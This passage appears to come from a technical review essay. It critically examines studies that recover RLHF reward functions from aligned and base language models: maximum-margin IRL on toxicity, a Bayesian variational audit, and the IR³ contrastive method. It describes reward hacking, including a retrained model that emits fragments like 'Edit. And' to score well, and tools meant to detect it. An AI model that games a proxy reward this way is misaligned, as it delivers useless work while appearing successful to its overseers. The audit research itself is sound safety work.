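| Toxic sentences classified correctly (appendix) | 50% | 95.2% |
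| Accuracy implied by the appendix | 74.6% | 84.6% |

The last row is the plain average of the two rows above it, since the test set has equal numbers of both kinds. For the 70M model, it is almost ten points below the figure in the main text. The accuracy of "up to 85%" in the abstract matches the implied 84.6% for the 410M model but not the 88.52%. The figure in the first version's abstract was 80.40%. On 500 sentences, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.2 points, so neither 84.15% nor 88.52% can come from a single pass over the test set. They may be averages over several runs.

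Some of the gap could be due to the cut-off. The appendix seems to count a sentence as toxic if its score is below zero, but nothing in the fitting makes zero a meaningful cut-off. The 70M reward averaged 11.06 for non-toxic sentences (standard deviation 5.78) and 1.07 for toxic ones (standard deviation 4.89), so a toxic sentence with an average score counts as non-toxic. (The paper's wording swaps the two averages, but its discussion makes clear that this is a slip.) If the scores in each class are roughly normally distributed, moving the cut-off to about 5.6 would raise accuracy to around 82%, and the AUROC would be about 91%. The same calculation for the 410M reward gives an accuracy of about 91% and an AUROC of about 97%.

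So the recovered rewards order the sentences better than the appendix suggests. The 410M reward also separates the two classes better than the 70M reward does. Its class averages are 26 points apart, compared with 10 for the 70M reward. The larger margin setting may explain part of that difference, but the 410M gap is still larger when measured in units of the spread within each class (2.7 versus 1.9).

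Joselowitz and colleagues also rewrote some test sentences to see how the scores changed. They report that adding toxic words makes the recovered reward negative, but their figures show this only for the 410M model. When they added swearing to a comment about medieval Balkan history, the training reward fell from 5.19 to −1.92, and the reward recovered from the 410M model fell from 16.02 to −9.58. The reward recovered from the 70M model fell from 15.87 to 1.77 but stayed positive.

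A polite paraphrase of a comment about Wikipedia's deletion rules gave a more worrying result. The training reward barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28, but the 70M reward fell from 14.29 to 6.62 and the 410M reward from 18.28 to 7.75. These drops are about 77% and 41% of the gap between the average rewards for toxic and non-toxic sentences. The recovered rewards are evidently sensitive to something in the wording that the training reward ignored, and they would reward a model trained on them for adapting to it.

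### Retraining

Joselowitz and colleagues ran the retraining test on both models and measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts over 15 random seeds:

| Reward used in RLHF | 70M, toxicity probability | 70M, mean toxicity | 410M, toxicity probability | 410M, mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.38% | 0.157 | 23.65% | 0.255 |
| Training reward | 6.71 ± 0.37% | 0.131 | 22.16 ± 1.16% | 0.219 |
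| Recovered reward | 6.15 ± 1.02% | 0.127 | 22.29 ± 0.55% | 0.221 |
| Recovered reward after failed RLHF | 16.51 ± 3.24% | 0.194 | 23.60 ± 0.46% | 0.236 |

For the 70M model, the recovered reward lowered toxicity about as much as the training reward did. The difference between them is smaller than the variation between seeds, although the paper presents the recovered reward as better.

The 410M results are weaker evidence, even though they appear to match more closely. RLHF with the training reward had cut the toxicity probability by only 1.5 points, or 6% of its starting value, compared with 46% for the smaller model. Any reward that barely changed the model would therefore have given a similar result. Even the reward from the failed run gave a toxicity probability within 1.5 points of that from the training reward, although mean toxicity distinguishes the two somewhat better.

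The test also compares the retrained and aligned models only on toxicity, so the two could match even if one writes ordinary sentences and the other writes bland fragments. And since RLHF with any decent toxicity classifier should make a model less toxic, success here confirms that the recovered reward measures toxicity but doesn't show whether the aligned model was needed to find it.

### When RLHF failed

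Joselowitz and colleagues repeated the reward recovery with models whose RLHF had worked poorly. Most outputs had nearly the same toxicity score before and after training. The reward recovered from the 70M model classified every test sentence as non-toxic, for an accuracy of 50%. The reward from the 410M model correctly classified 97.6% of the non-toxic sentences but only 18.4% of the toxic ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%. Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that IRL can serve as a diagnostic for RLHF quality.

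For the 70M model, the 50% is largely a result of the cut-off at zero. Its scores for the two classes averaged 406.15 and 407.34, with standard deviations of about 1, so every sentence was hundreds of points above the cut-off. But with so little spread, the gap of 1.2 is not chance. If the scores are roughly normal, one class scores higher than the other in about 80% of pairs. The paper names the toxic class first, as it did for the good models, where that order was wrong. If it is wrong here too, this reward ranks toxic sentences above harmless ones most of the time. That would fit the retraining result, in which the toxicity probability rose from 12.38% to 16.51%.

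An auditor could learn little from such a failure. A recovered reward might classify toxic text badly because RLHF changed nothing, because RLHF taught the model something unrelated to toxicity, or because the features or the cut-off were wrong. Joselowitz and colleagues compared toxicity scores before and after training to establish that RLHF had failed. This comparison can be done without IRL, using only a toxicity classifier and samples from both models.

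### Sixty reward models

The paper examines 60 learned reward models, which appear to be the successive states of one run of 60 epochs. Eight of those for the 70M model classified the test sentences about equally well despite having different weights. According to Joselowitz and colleagues, some of the eight penalise toxic sentences more heavily, some give higher rewards to non-toxic ones, and two have the highest overall precision. They found seven similar models in the failed 410M condition. They consider this variety useful because a user can choose the reward model that suits the task, such as a more cautious one.

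The evidence that the rewards differ in character consists mainly of the average scores for the two classes. These averages cannot show whether two rewards differ in more than level and scale, which the comparison leaves undetermined anyway. Suppose one reward averages 10 for non-toxic sentences and 1 for toxic ones, while another averages 4 and −14. Doubling the first reward and subtracting 16 gives the second's averages without changing the order of any sentences, even though the second seems much harsher on toxicity. Whenever two rewards both give the non-toxic class the higher average, rescaling and shifting one can match its averages to the other's in this way. With a cut-off at zero, the shift alone would make one of them look cautious and the other permissive.

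Different weights don't show that the eight models disagree either, because the weight vectors may differ only in length, or along directions in which the hidden representations of these sentences hardly vary. A better check would be to compute Kendall's tau between each pair of models on the test sentences, or to compare their mistakes after giving each its own best cut-off, but the paper reports neither. Since the eight models probably come from nearby epochs of a single run, they also can't show how far apart two equally good rewards could be. Separate runs with different starting weights or different features would test that better.

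The undetermined scale also affects the robustness tests. Joselowitz and colleagues added random noise, apparently to the weights, and found that the 70M reward kept its accuracy up to a standard deviation of 0.005, while the 410M reward kept its accuracy under more noise. Doubling all the weights would make a reward twice as resistant to such noise without improving it. They acknowledge a similar problem in the failed condition, where very large scores made useless reward models look robust.

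Being able to choose among rewards helps someone who wants a toxicity filter, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what a company rewarded, since the choice then reflects the auditor's taste rather than the model's training. The same group has since changed its view, and Bou and colleagues treat non-identifiability as something to measure and reduce. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce it by concentrating on pairs where the recovered reward is wrong or uncertain, because many different rewards can explain the easy pairs. It adds a second component to the reward model to correct these failures, and introduces the failures gradually, from clear errors to subtle ones.

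### Whether the aligned model was needed

The methods section says that in each pair, the aligned model wrote the non-toxic text and the base model wrote the toxic text, both in response to the same prompt. But the description of the data says that the batches came from the labelled Jigsaw sentences, with toxic ones representing the model before RLHF and non-toxic ones the model afterwards, and that the aim was to learn from "perfect demonstrations". The test sentences printed in the paper are long arguments between Wikipedia editors, which a 70M model would struggle to write.

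The toxicity figures also suggest that the sentences were human comments sorted by their labels. The paper gives the base models toxicity ratios of 5.6% and 6.8% on the 2,000 Jigsaw prompts. If these are shares of toxic continuations, one continuation per prompt would yield about 112 toxic texts from the smaller model and 135 from the larger, far fewer than the 1,000 in the data set. RLHF also barely changed the 410M model, and in the failed condition a lack of change was supposed to make recovery impossible. Yet the 410M reward was the more accurate of the two. This makes sense if neither model wrote any of the text from which the main rewards were recovered.

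The failed condition, however, seems to have used real outputs, since an appendix attributes its results to the small change in toxicity between the two models' texts. If so, the successful and failed conditions differ in the source of their texts as well as in the quality of RLHF, and the difference in their results may be due to either.

Even if every sentence did come from the models, there is an objection to how the investigators paired them. The preferred text was always non-toxic and the other always toxic, so a function that learns to tell them apart will learn about toxicity whatever RLHF rewarded. Suppose a developer had trained the note-writer only to be brief. Both the base and aligned versions would still write the occasional threat and plenty of civil notes. An investigator who paired civil notes from the aligned model with threats from the base model would infer a reward for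 civility that the developer never used.

Features from a language model are good enough to detect toxicity without IRL. *Toxicity Detection for Free* separates toxic from benign prompts with a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the scores a language model gives to possible first tokens of its reply. The paper used models with safety training and classified prompts, so its result makes the objection plausible for the Pythia models but doesn't test it on them.

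The paper's figures allow a partial test of whether a recovered reward captured the training reward rather than the labels. If it did, it should make the same mistakes as the training reward. The failed 70M reward classified every sentence as non-toxic and agreed with the training reward on 64.2% of them, so the training reward must have classified 321 of the 500 test sentences as non-toxic. Together with the figures for the good 410M reward, this implies that the training reward missed 77 of the 250 toxic sentences and wrongly flagged 6 of the 250 non-toxic ones.

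The good 70M reward caught about 40 (52%) of the 77 toxic sentences that the training reward had missed, and about 85 (49%) of the 173 that the training reward had caught. (The paper's percentage may also include some of the six false alarms, in which case the shares could be as far apart as 44% and 53%.) So the recovered reward was hardly more likely to miss the toxic sentences that the training reward had missed than to miss the others. Two classifiers that had learned the labels separately could produce this pattern, but a copy of the training reward should not.

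The same check provides little information about the 410M reward, which agreed with the training reward on 72% of the sentences. Given how often each reward classifies a sentence as toxic, the agreement had to be between 68% and 75%, with about 70% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

Joselowitz and colleagues count it as a success that the recovered rewards predict the labels slightly better than the training reward does. But the aligned models learned about toxicity during RLHF only through the training reward, which was right on about 83% of the test sentences, so a faithful copy of that reward would be right about equally often. A linear function might smooth out some of the training reward's errors, which could explain a small improvement, but information from the labels is the more obvious explanation.

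Selecting pairs by label can also hide part of the reward. In the adjective task, made-up words fell from 132 of 500 outputs to one because the training reward gave them 0 and harmless adjectives about 0.5. Made-up words were on neither list, so they never entered a pair. A comparison of all the outputs would have included them, and the counts alone would have shown that the reward favoured listed harmless adjectives over both toxic and made-up ones.

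One control would be to leave out the aligned model, take both the non-toxic and the toxic texts from the base model, and fit the same function with the same loss. If the resulting reward classified the test sentences just as well, the aligned model would have contributed nothing to the accuracy. Another control would be to train an aligned model on the opposite reward, so that it becomes more toxic, and compare all of its outputs with those of the base model, without sorting them by label. A method that infers the reward from behaviour should then return a preference for toxic text, while pairs selected by label, as before, would still produce a preference for harmless text. The second control would settle the question, and a small research group could run it, because both models are small and the sentences have been public since jaredjoss posted *jigsaw-long-2000* in April 2024.

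## A Bayesian audit of models trained for low toxicity and helpfulness

Bou and colleagues, all five of whom had worked on the maximum-margin study, take one reply from the base model and one from the aligned model for every prompt, instead of sorting texts by label as that study did. They infer a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single reward. The first version of their work, from October 2025, covered only toxicity. The version they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 also covers helpfulness.

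### From paired replies to a distribution over rewards

The main experiments use six models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters: three from the Pythia family, two from the SmolLM family, and Llama-3.2-1B. Later experiments add Llama-3.1-8B. RLHF against the toxicity classifier worked much better than it had in the earlier study. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, 12% to 26% of the base models' continuations were toxic, compared with 2% or less for most of the aligned models. Pythia-70M moved unusually far from its base model, so the researchers read samples to check that its text was still coherent.

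The recovered reward is again linear. The features $\phi(o)$ of a reply are the average of a language model's hidden states over the text, rescaled so that each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 across the training texts. The reward is $\theta^\top\phi(o)$, and the prior gives every weight in $\theta$ a Gaussian distribution around zero. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula,

$$P(o^+\succ o^-\mid\theta)=\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)]\big),$$

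where $o^+$ is the aligned model's reply, $o^-$ the base model's, and $\alpha$ a fixed scale.

Bradley–Terry normally models a person's choice between two replies. Nobody chose between these, but the formula still applies if we read it as the probability that the aligned model wrote $o^+$ and the base model $o^-$, rather than the other way round. Suppose we see a threat and a proposal to talk, one from each version of the note-writer. In the example with $\beta=1$, the aligned model writes the proposal with probability 0.529 and the base model writes the threat with probability 0.5, which multiply to 0.265. The opposite attribution has probability $0.179\times0.2=0.036$. The odds that the aligned model wrote the proposal are therefore about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. Bradley–Terry gives the same probability from the two notes' log-ratio rewards, which are 2 points apart. With enough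 pairs and a flexible enough reward function, the method would therefore recover the log-ratio reward without using any output probabilities. It would also inherit any distortions in the log-ratio, such as those caused by ending training too early.

An example with a single feature shows how the updating works. The feature is the number of times "please" appears, its weight has a prior variance of 1, and $\alpha=1$. If the aligned model's note contains one more "please" than the base model's in each of ten pairs, the weight's posterior mean is about 1.7 and its posterior variance is about 0.44. The weight is probably positive, but anything from 0.5 to 3 is still plausible.

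With thousands of weights, the posterior has no simple formula. Ramachandran and Amir explored theirs with a Markov chain, a random walk that spends most of its time among the more probable rewards, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a successor to their sampler. Bou and colleagues use variational inference, which looks for the closest match to the posterior within a simpler family of distributions. Their family treats every weight as an independent Gaussian with its own mean and variance. They choose these to maximise

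$$\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln\sigma(\alpha\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi_i)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}),$$

where $q$ is the approximate posterior and $\Delta\phi_i$ the difference in features within pair $i$. The first term is higher when the weights put the aligned model's replies ahead, and the second charges for moving away from the prior. The researchers split the pairs into five equal rounds, run 3,000 optimisation steps on each, and use the posterior from one round as the prior for the next.

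### Accuracy on the two tasks

For helpfulness, the known reward was a public reward model built on GPT-2, and the data came from Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. These are the results for the two Llama models:

| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| AUROC, single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
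| F1, single texts | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Calibration error, single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |

A pairwise accuracy of 75% is not necessarily poor, because the aligned model's reply always counts as the better one and the two models often write similar replies. In the note-writer example, even the true reward would order only 71% of pairs correctly, if ties count as half right. The maximum for the Llama models is unknown.

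On the other hand, toxicity alone probably cannot explain the 75%. The highest share of toxic replies for any of the six models was 26%. If the base model's share were that high and the aligned model's were zero, a reward that always ranked non-toxic replies above toxic ones, and chose at random when both were non-toxic, would get 63% of the pairs right. The recovered reward must therefore be using other differences between the models, unless the test prompts provoked much more toxicity than the high-risk set did. Some of these could be finer differences in the classifier's score, since RLHF would also have favoured mild replies over slightly less mild ones. Others could be habits of style unrelated to toxicity. Testing how often the recovered reward agrees with the training reward on pairs of replies from the same model would help to separate the two.

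The single-text figures are better evidence that the reward measures toxicity, because they are scored against a toxicity classifier. The increase in AUROC from 0.832 to 0.916 is large, and the paper presents the general pattern as evidence that reward recovery improves with scale. But the features in each audit come from the language model being audited, so toxicity may just be easier to find in Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, whatever RLHF did to the model. Auditing both aligned models with the same features could test this.

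For helpfulness, the pairwise accuracy is only slightly lower than for toxicity, so the method can still distinguish the two models' replies. But the AUROC is much lower, and it did not improve with the larger model. One explanation is that the recovered reward mostly reflects side effects of helpfulness training, such as length or formatting, which identify the aligned model without closely matching the reward used to train it.

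Another possible explanation is that helpfulness depends on the prompt. A recipe for lentil soup is helpful in reply to some prompts and useless in reply to others, while a threat is toxic in reply to almost any prompt. If the features come from the reply alone, as the notation $\phi(o)$ suggests, no choice of weights could capture this dependence. The AUROC also pools replies to different prompts, so the undetermined prompt constants may have lowered it. The test with pairs from the same model would help here too, because both replies would answer the same prompt. I suspect all of these factors contribute, but we can't tell from the reported numbers how much each one does.

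The paper also reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, but these are hard to reconcile with its accuracy figures. If a reward ranks the wrong reply higher, the squared error for that pair is at least 0.25. The 1B model orders 24.8% of the toxicity pairs wrongly, so its Brier score should be at least 0.062, but the paper reports 0.053. On helpfulness the minimum is 0.069, and the paper reports 0.051. The Brier scores must therefore use different pairs or a different standard of "right" from the accuracy figures. For instance, they might compare the recovered probabilities with those implied by the training reward.

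The predictions also seem to have been overconfident before correction. The median predictive entropy for pairs, which measures uncertainty, was about 0.2 after the first round, or roughly 95% confidence, and close to zero by the third. If half of the predictions are nearly certain and only three quarters of all predictions are right, good calibration would require every confident prediction to be correct and the rest to be no better than chance. The reported calibration errors were measured after Platt scaling, which fits two extra parameters to make the probabilities better match known outcomes. For single texts, Platt scaling needs toxicity labels, so an auditor must already suspect that RLHF penalised toxicity.

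### Whether five rounds removed the ambiguity

The paper claims that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability in the reward space". The main evidence is this comparison for Llama-3.2-1B on toxicity:

| | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUROC, single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior covariance | −196 | −897 |
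| Mutual information, single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |

When the weights are independent, the log-determinant is the sum of their log variances, so a lower value means a narrower posterior. Mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty about a prediction comes from not knowing the weights. It fell by about half, so much of that uncertainty remained.

The log-determinant looks more extreme only because it sums over many weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents each token by 2,048 numbers, so the reward presumably has 2,048 weights. Dividing −897 by 2,048 gives −0.44, which corresponds to a geometric mean variance of about 0.65 per weight. The implementation details don't give a value for the prior variance. If it was 1, the usual choice, the standard deviation of a typical weight fell from 1 to 0.80. The variance of the reward for a training text would then still be, on average, at least 65%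 of what it was before the method was given any pairs.

The contraction may have been uneven. If 195 weights ended with a variance of 0.01 and the other 1,853 kept their original variance, the log-determinant would also be about −897. The estimates would then be more precise for some features, but most of the reward function would remain as uncertain as before.

The same arithmetic undermines the comparison between model sizes. The 8B model has a log-determinant of −1,285 on toxicity, which the paper presents as a sign that its reward is more identifiable. But this model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so the variance per weight is about 0.73, which means its weights are less certain on average than those of the 1B model.

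The amount of data used in the single-round run also matters. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every pair, in any order, so exact updating gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive in one batch or five. The variational approximation could introduce some discrepancy, but there is no obvious reason for it to be this large.

The description of the comparison does not give the number of pairs used in the single round. Elsewhere the paper uses "single-round inference" for the posterior after the first of the five rounds, based on only a fifth of the pairs. The numbers fit this reading. With a prior variance of 1 and the evidence spread evenly over the weights, five times the evidence that produces −196 would produce about −833, fairly close to −897. With a prior variance of 10, it would produce about −3,300. Pairwise accuracy doesn't fit this reading, because the paper's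 plots show it rising over the rounds, while in this comparison it is slightly higher after a single round.

If the single round used a fifth of the pairs, the comparison shows that more data narrows the posterior. If it used all of them, the gap must come from the optimisation or from counting some evidence more than once. Either way, dividing the data into rounds did not remove any ambiguity.

### How a posterior contracts around a wrong reward

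The paper treats the steady fall of the log-determinant as direct evidence that non-identifiability is shrinking, and says that conflicting or uninformative pairs would make it rise. But for this model, the log-determinant cannot rise if the optimisation works. At the optimum of each round, the variance $\sigma_j^2$ of weight $j$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{0,j}^2}+\alpha^2\sum_i(\Delta\phi_{ij})^2\,\mathbb{E}_q[s_i(1-s_i)],$$

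where $\sigma_{0,j}^2$ is the variance at the start of the round and $s_i$ the predicted probability that the aligned model's reply in pair $i$ comes out ahead. Nothing in the sum can be negative, so every round leaves each variance the same or smaller, whatever the pairs contain.

Conflicting pairs can even narrow the posterior more than consistent ones. In the earlier example, ten pairs that all favoured "please" gave a variance of 0.44. If five pairs favour it and five go against it, the posterior centres on zero with a variance of about 0.30, because $s(1-s)$ is largest when the prediction is 50%. The narrower posterior is reasonable, since the evidence now suggests that "please" makes little difference. But a low log-determinant therefore does not show that the method has found a clear reward signal.

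The log-determinant also doesn't depend on whether the reward has the right sign. If an investigator accidentally swapped the two replies in every pair, all the feature differences and the means of the weights would change sign, but the variances would stay the same. The audit would then report a preference for toxic text with the same log-determinant of −897.

A subtler problem is that the independent Gaussians hide the kind of ambiguity that an auditor most needs to see. Suppose "please" and "kind regards" always appear together in the notes. The pairs can then determine only the sum of the two weights, because a reward for either phrase alone or for some of each would explain them equally well. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the difference between them has a variance of 2, and no number of such pairs can reduce it. But the approximation calculates each weight's variance separately.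 If the evidence adds 9 to the right-hand side of the formula above, each variance falls to 0.1, which implies a variance of 0.2 for the difference, a tenth of the correct value.

Hidden states contain many correlated features, so this probably affected the Llama results too. A Gaussian posterior that also represents correlations between weights would avoid the problem, and it should be feasible to compute with 2,048 weights. Another option is to reduce the number of features. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) first trained a compact set of features for Atari games, then drew 100,000 samples from the posterior over rewards in five minutes on a laptop.

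Even an exact posterior can settle on a wrong reward when none of the candidate rewards is right. Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that when the model is wrong, a variational posterior centres on the parameters whose predictions are closest to the real data in KL divergence. In this audit, those are the parameters that best predict which model wrote which reply. If RLHF rewarded only civility but also happened to make replies shorter, brevity helps to identify the aligned model, and the best-fitting reward may include a bonus for short replies. If it does, another thousand pairs with the same pattern will concentrate the posterior further on rewards with that bonus.

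An investigator would need a different kind of evidence to detect this error. They could look for prompts to which the aligned model gives long but civil replies, or compare it with a second model trained on the same reward from a different starting point.

### Reward variance as a warning of unfamiliar input

The posterior gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each text. Bou and colleagues propose using the variance as a warning that the recovered reward may be unreliable. They test this by adding irrelevant keywords to some prompts and measuring how well different scores identify the resulting outputs. The reward variance identifies them with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, depending on the share of outputs that come from these prompts. The mean recovered reward achieves 0.63 to 0.71 and a RoBERTa toxicity classifier 0.55 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

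The classifier is a weak baseline because it is designed to measure toxicity, and a good toxicity classifier should ignore irrelevant keywords. A more informative baseline would detect unusual text without any knowledge of the reward.

The paper's own data suggest that such a detector would do about as well. The reward variance has a correlation of 0.989 with the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which measures how far a text is from the average training text relative to the normal spread of the features. The researchers take this as confirmation that the method recognises when it is on unfamiliar ground. But with independent weights, the variance of a text's reward is

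$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)]=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\phi_j(o)^2.$$

The features have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training texts, so if all the $\sigma_j^2$ are equal, this is just a multiple of the squared distance from the average training text. They are equal in the prior, before the method has used any pairs. Learning changes the $\sigma_j^2$ somewhat, and a Mahalanobis distance that allows for correlations between features would match less closely. But a text that is far from the average by one measure is usually far from it by the other, so the correlation would be high even if the recovered reward were completely wrong.

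The variance is still useful as a warning about unfamiliar text. An auditor who has only seen replies to customer complaints should not trust the recovered reward on poetry, and the square root of the variance measures that uncertainty in the same units as the reward.

Marking prompts with high reward variance would not detect the shortcuts that matter most in an audit. The paper describes the marked prompts as "shortcut-prone", but a shortcut that the aligned model had learned would appear throughout its replies. If RLHF had taught the note-writer to end every note with "kind regards", the phrase would be common in the training pairs, so the recovered reward would favour it with low variance. A better test would be to plant a shortcut in the training reward, run RLHF, and check whether the audit finds it.

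### Retraining on the recovered reward

In the retraining test, the researchers ran PPO on the base Llama-3.2-1B model with the reward from each round. The round-1 reward led to reward hacking. By the end of training, when prompted with a complaint about writers who profit from other people's pain, the model wrote only "Edit. And". Fragments like this contain no insults, but they are useless as text. The final toxicity was also worse than with the later rewards.

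With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, the replies were fluent and mostly stayed on topic. Over five runs, toxicity on prompts outside the training set fell about as much as it did with the training reward. The average reward and the KL divergence also followed similar paths during training. This result is stronger than the earlier study's result for its 410M model, which had barely changed. The sample replies are weaker evidence because the paper prints continuations of only two prompts for each round, and one from round 4 still contains a swear word.

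Rounds 1 and 2 show that pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to how a reward behaves in training. If the single-round run in the earlier comparison is round 1, its reward had a pairwise accuracy of 0.760, slightly higher than the final reward's. Both rewards ordered the two models' texts about equally well. But PPO searched for the highest-scoring texts, including ones that neither model would normally write, and the round-1 reward was badly wrong about those.

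The paper concludes that the posterior must contract before anyone uses the reward for alignment. But PPO used only the posterior mean, so the posterior's width could not affect training directly. The estimate of the weights changed between the rounds, and it was based on twice as many pairs after the second. A logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights would produce a similar estimate from the same pairs, without a posterior. Testing whether the Bayesian method helped would require retraining on that estimate too. Repeating round 1 with a different fifth of the pairs would also help check whether the first fifth was an unlucky sample.

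Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, likewise fit a distribution over rewards and train on its mean. They start from replies that people have labelled as better or worse, and aim to learn a good reward for training a new model rather than recover the reward that produced an existing one. With GPT-2 as the reward model, their method agreed with the human labels on 72.4% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, against 69.4% for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. After PPO, however, 97% of the comparisons between the resulting models on that task were ties.

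Brown and colleagues use more of the distribution than its mean. They calculate how well a policy would do under many sampled rewards and derive a lower bound that its performance very probably meets. A policy with a high average but a low bound may be exploiting errors in the reward, so comparing the two can reveal reward hacking. PPO could use the same idea, for example by subtracting two standard deviations from the reward of each reply. Fragments such as "Edit. And" are unlike most of the replies in the training pairs, so their rewards would probably have high variance and the deduction would be large. If the round-1 reward then produced fluent text, that would be direct evidence that the posterior's width is useful for more than describing the fit.

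## Contrastive reconstruction and the detection of reward hacking

Beigi, Jin and colleagues released IR³ in February 2026 as a tool for finding and repairing reward hacking, in which a model scores highly on the training reward through features that don't make its replies better. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) traces the problem to using proxies that only partly track what people want, such as user ratings as a measure of helpful conversation. For example, if annotators tend to prefer longer notes to the neighbour, RLHF may produce notes full of padding.

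IR³ has three stages. The first recovers a reward by comparing the replies of the aligned and base models. The second splits that reward into features and flags those that seem responsible for a hack. The third retrains the aligned model to stop relying on the flagged features.

The IR³ paper was still a preprint in June 2026, when three of its researchers cited it as one in a follow-up study, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026). No independent group seems to have replicated IR³ yet.

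### Picking one reply out of five

For each prompt, the researchers draw one reply from the aligned model and four from the base model. A network reads the prompt and gives each reply a score $\hat R(p,o)$. Training adjusts the network so that the aligned model's reply, $o^+$, stands out from the other four. The loss for one set of five is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\hat R(p,o^+)}}{e^{\hat R(p,o^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{\hat R(p,o_j^-)}}.$$

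This is the InfoNCE loss, common in contrastive learning, where networks learn by distinguishing a true match from false ones. The researchers therefore call the method contrastive IRL.

To see why the scores amount to a reward, suppose someone shuffles the five replies and asks which one the aligned model wrote. If it was reply $i$, the probability of drawing this set is

$$\pi^*(o_i|p)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\text{base}}(o_j|p)=\frac{\pi^*(o_i|p)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(o_i|p)}\prod_{j}\pi_{\text{base}}(o_j|p).$$

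The last product runs over all five replies, so it is the same whichever reply we suspect, and it cancels when we compare the suspects. What remains is the ratio of the two models' probabilities. If RLHF reached its optimum, this ratio is $e^{R(p,o_i)/\beta}/Z(p)$. All five replies answer the same prompt, so $Z(p)$ cancels too. The probability that the aligned model wrote reply $i$ is then

$$\frac{e^{R(p,o_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{R(p,o_j)/\beta}}.$$

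The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these, which requires $\hat R$ to equal $R/\beta$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The network can learn this from samples alone, without either model's output probabilities or an estimate of $Z(p)$.

Suppose that the five notes are two threats, two complaints and one proposal to talk, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and that $\beta=1$. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and their sum over the five notes is 14.83. The probability that the aligned model wrote a given note is therefore about 50% for the proposal, 18% for each complaint and 7% for each threat. Even a network that had learned the true reward would assign its best guess a probability of only about 50%, so it shouldn't be trained to assign a probability near 100%.

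With one base reply instead of four, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry likelihood that Bou and colleagues used, so both methods estimate the log-ratio reward. Bou and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas IR³ trains a network with 98 million parameters that also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn rewards that depend on the prompt.

For a given reward, the posterior above provably does not depend on the base model's probabilities, but the reward that the network learns does. If RLHF stopped short of its optimum, the first cancellation still works, but the network learns the log-ratio reward with all its distortions. The network must also estimate scores for replies that appear in neither model's samples.

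### Five known rewards

To test the recovery, the researchers used Llama-2-7B as the base model and five existing reward models as training rewards. They report Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They also report how many of the top 10% of replies under one reward are in the top 10% under the other.

| Training reward | Spearman | Pairwise accuracy | Overlap in top 10% |
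|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The reported mean pairwise accuracy is 85.8%, although the five figures average 86.1%. A pair counts as correct if the recovered reward and the training reward score the same reply higher. This is a better standard than Bou and colleagues' test of which model wrote each reply. The training rewards are also richer than a toxicity classifier, so the results are better evidence of reward recovery than those of the two earlier studies.

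The correlations are weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. It gives a figure of at least 0.89 for every configuration, but only Ultra-RM reaches that on rank correlation. Three of the five reach it on Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. ArmoRM-8B, which combines several objectives, has the lowest result on every measure. Commercial training rewards are probably more like ArmoRM-8B than like a reward with a single objective.

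The 91% overlap in the top 10% is surprisingly high. Pearson's correlation averages about 0.89, which would imply an overlap of about two thirds if the scores were roughly normal. An overlap of 91% would require a correlation of about 0.99. Perhaps the best replies form a distinct, easily recognised group, or the researchers computed the overlap in some other way. This discrepancy matters because they use the overlap to argue that the recovered reward is accurate where hacking occurs.

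The Spearman correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 contrastive pairs to 0.84 with 10,000, 0.87 with 25,000 and 0.89 with 50,000, then stayed at 0.89 with 100,000. Enlarging the network from 24 to 98 million parameters raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.89, but enlarging it to 210 million did not raise it further. Using four base replies instead of one raised it from 0.86 to 0.89. These experiments seem to use Ultra-RM, the easiest of the five rewards, since the results at the default settings exactly match those for Ultra-RM.

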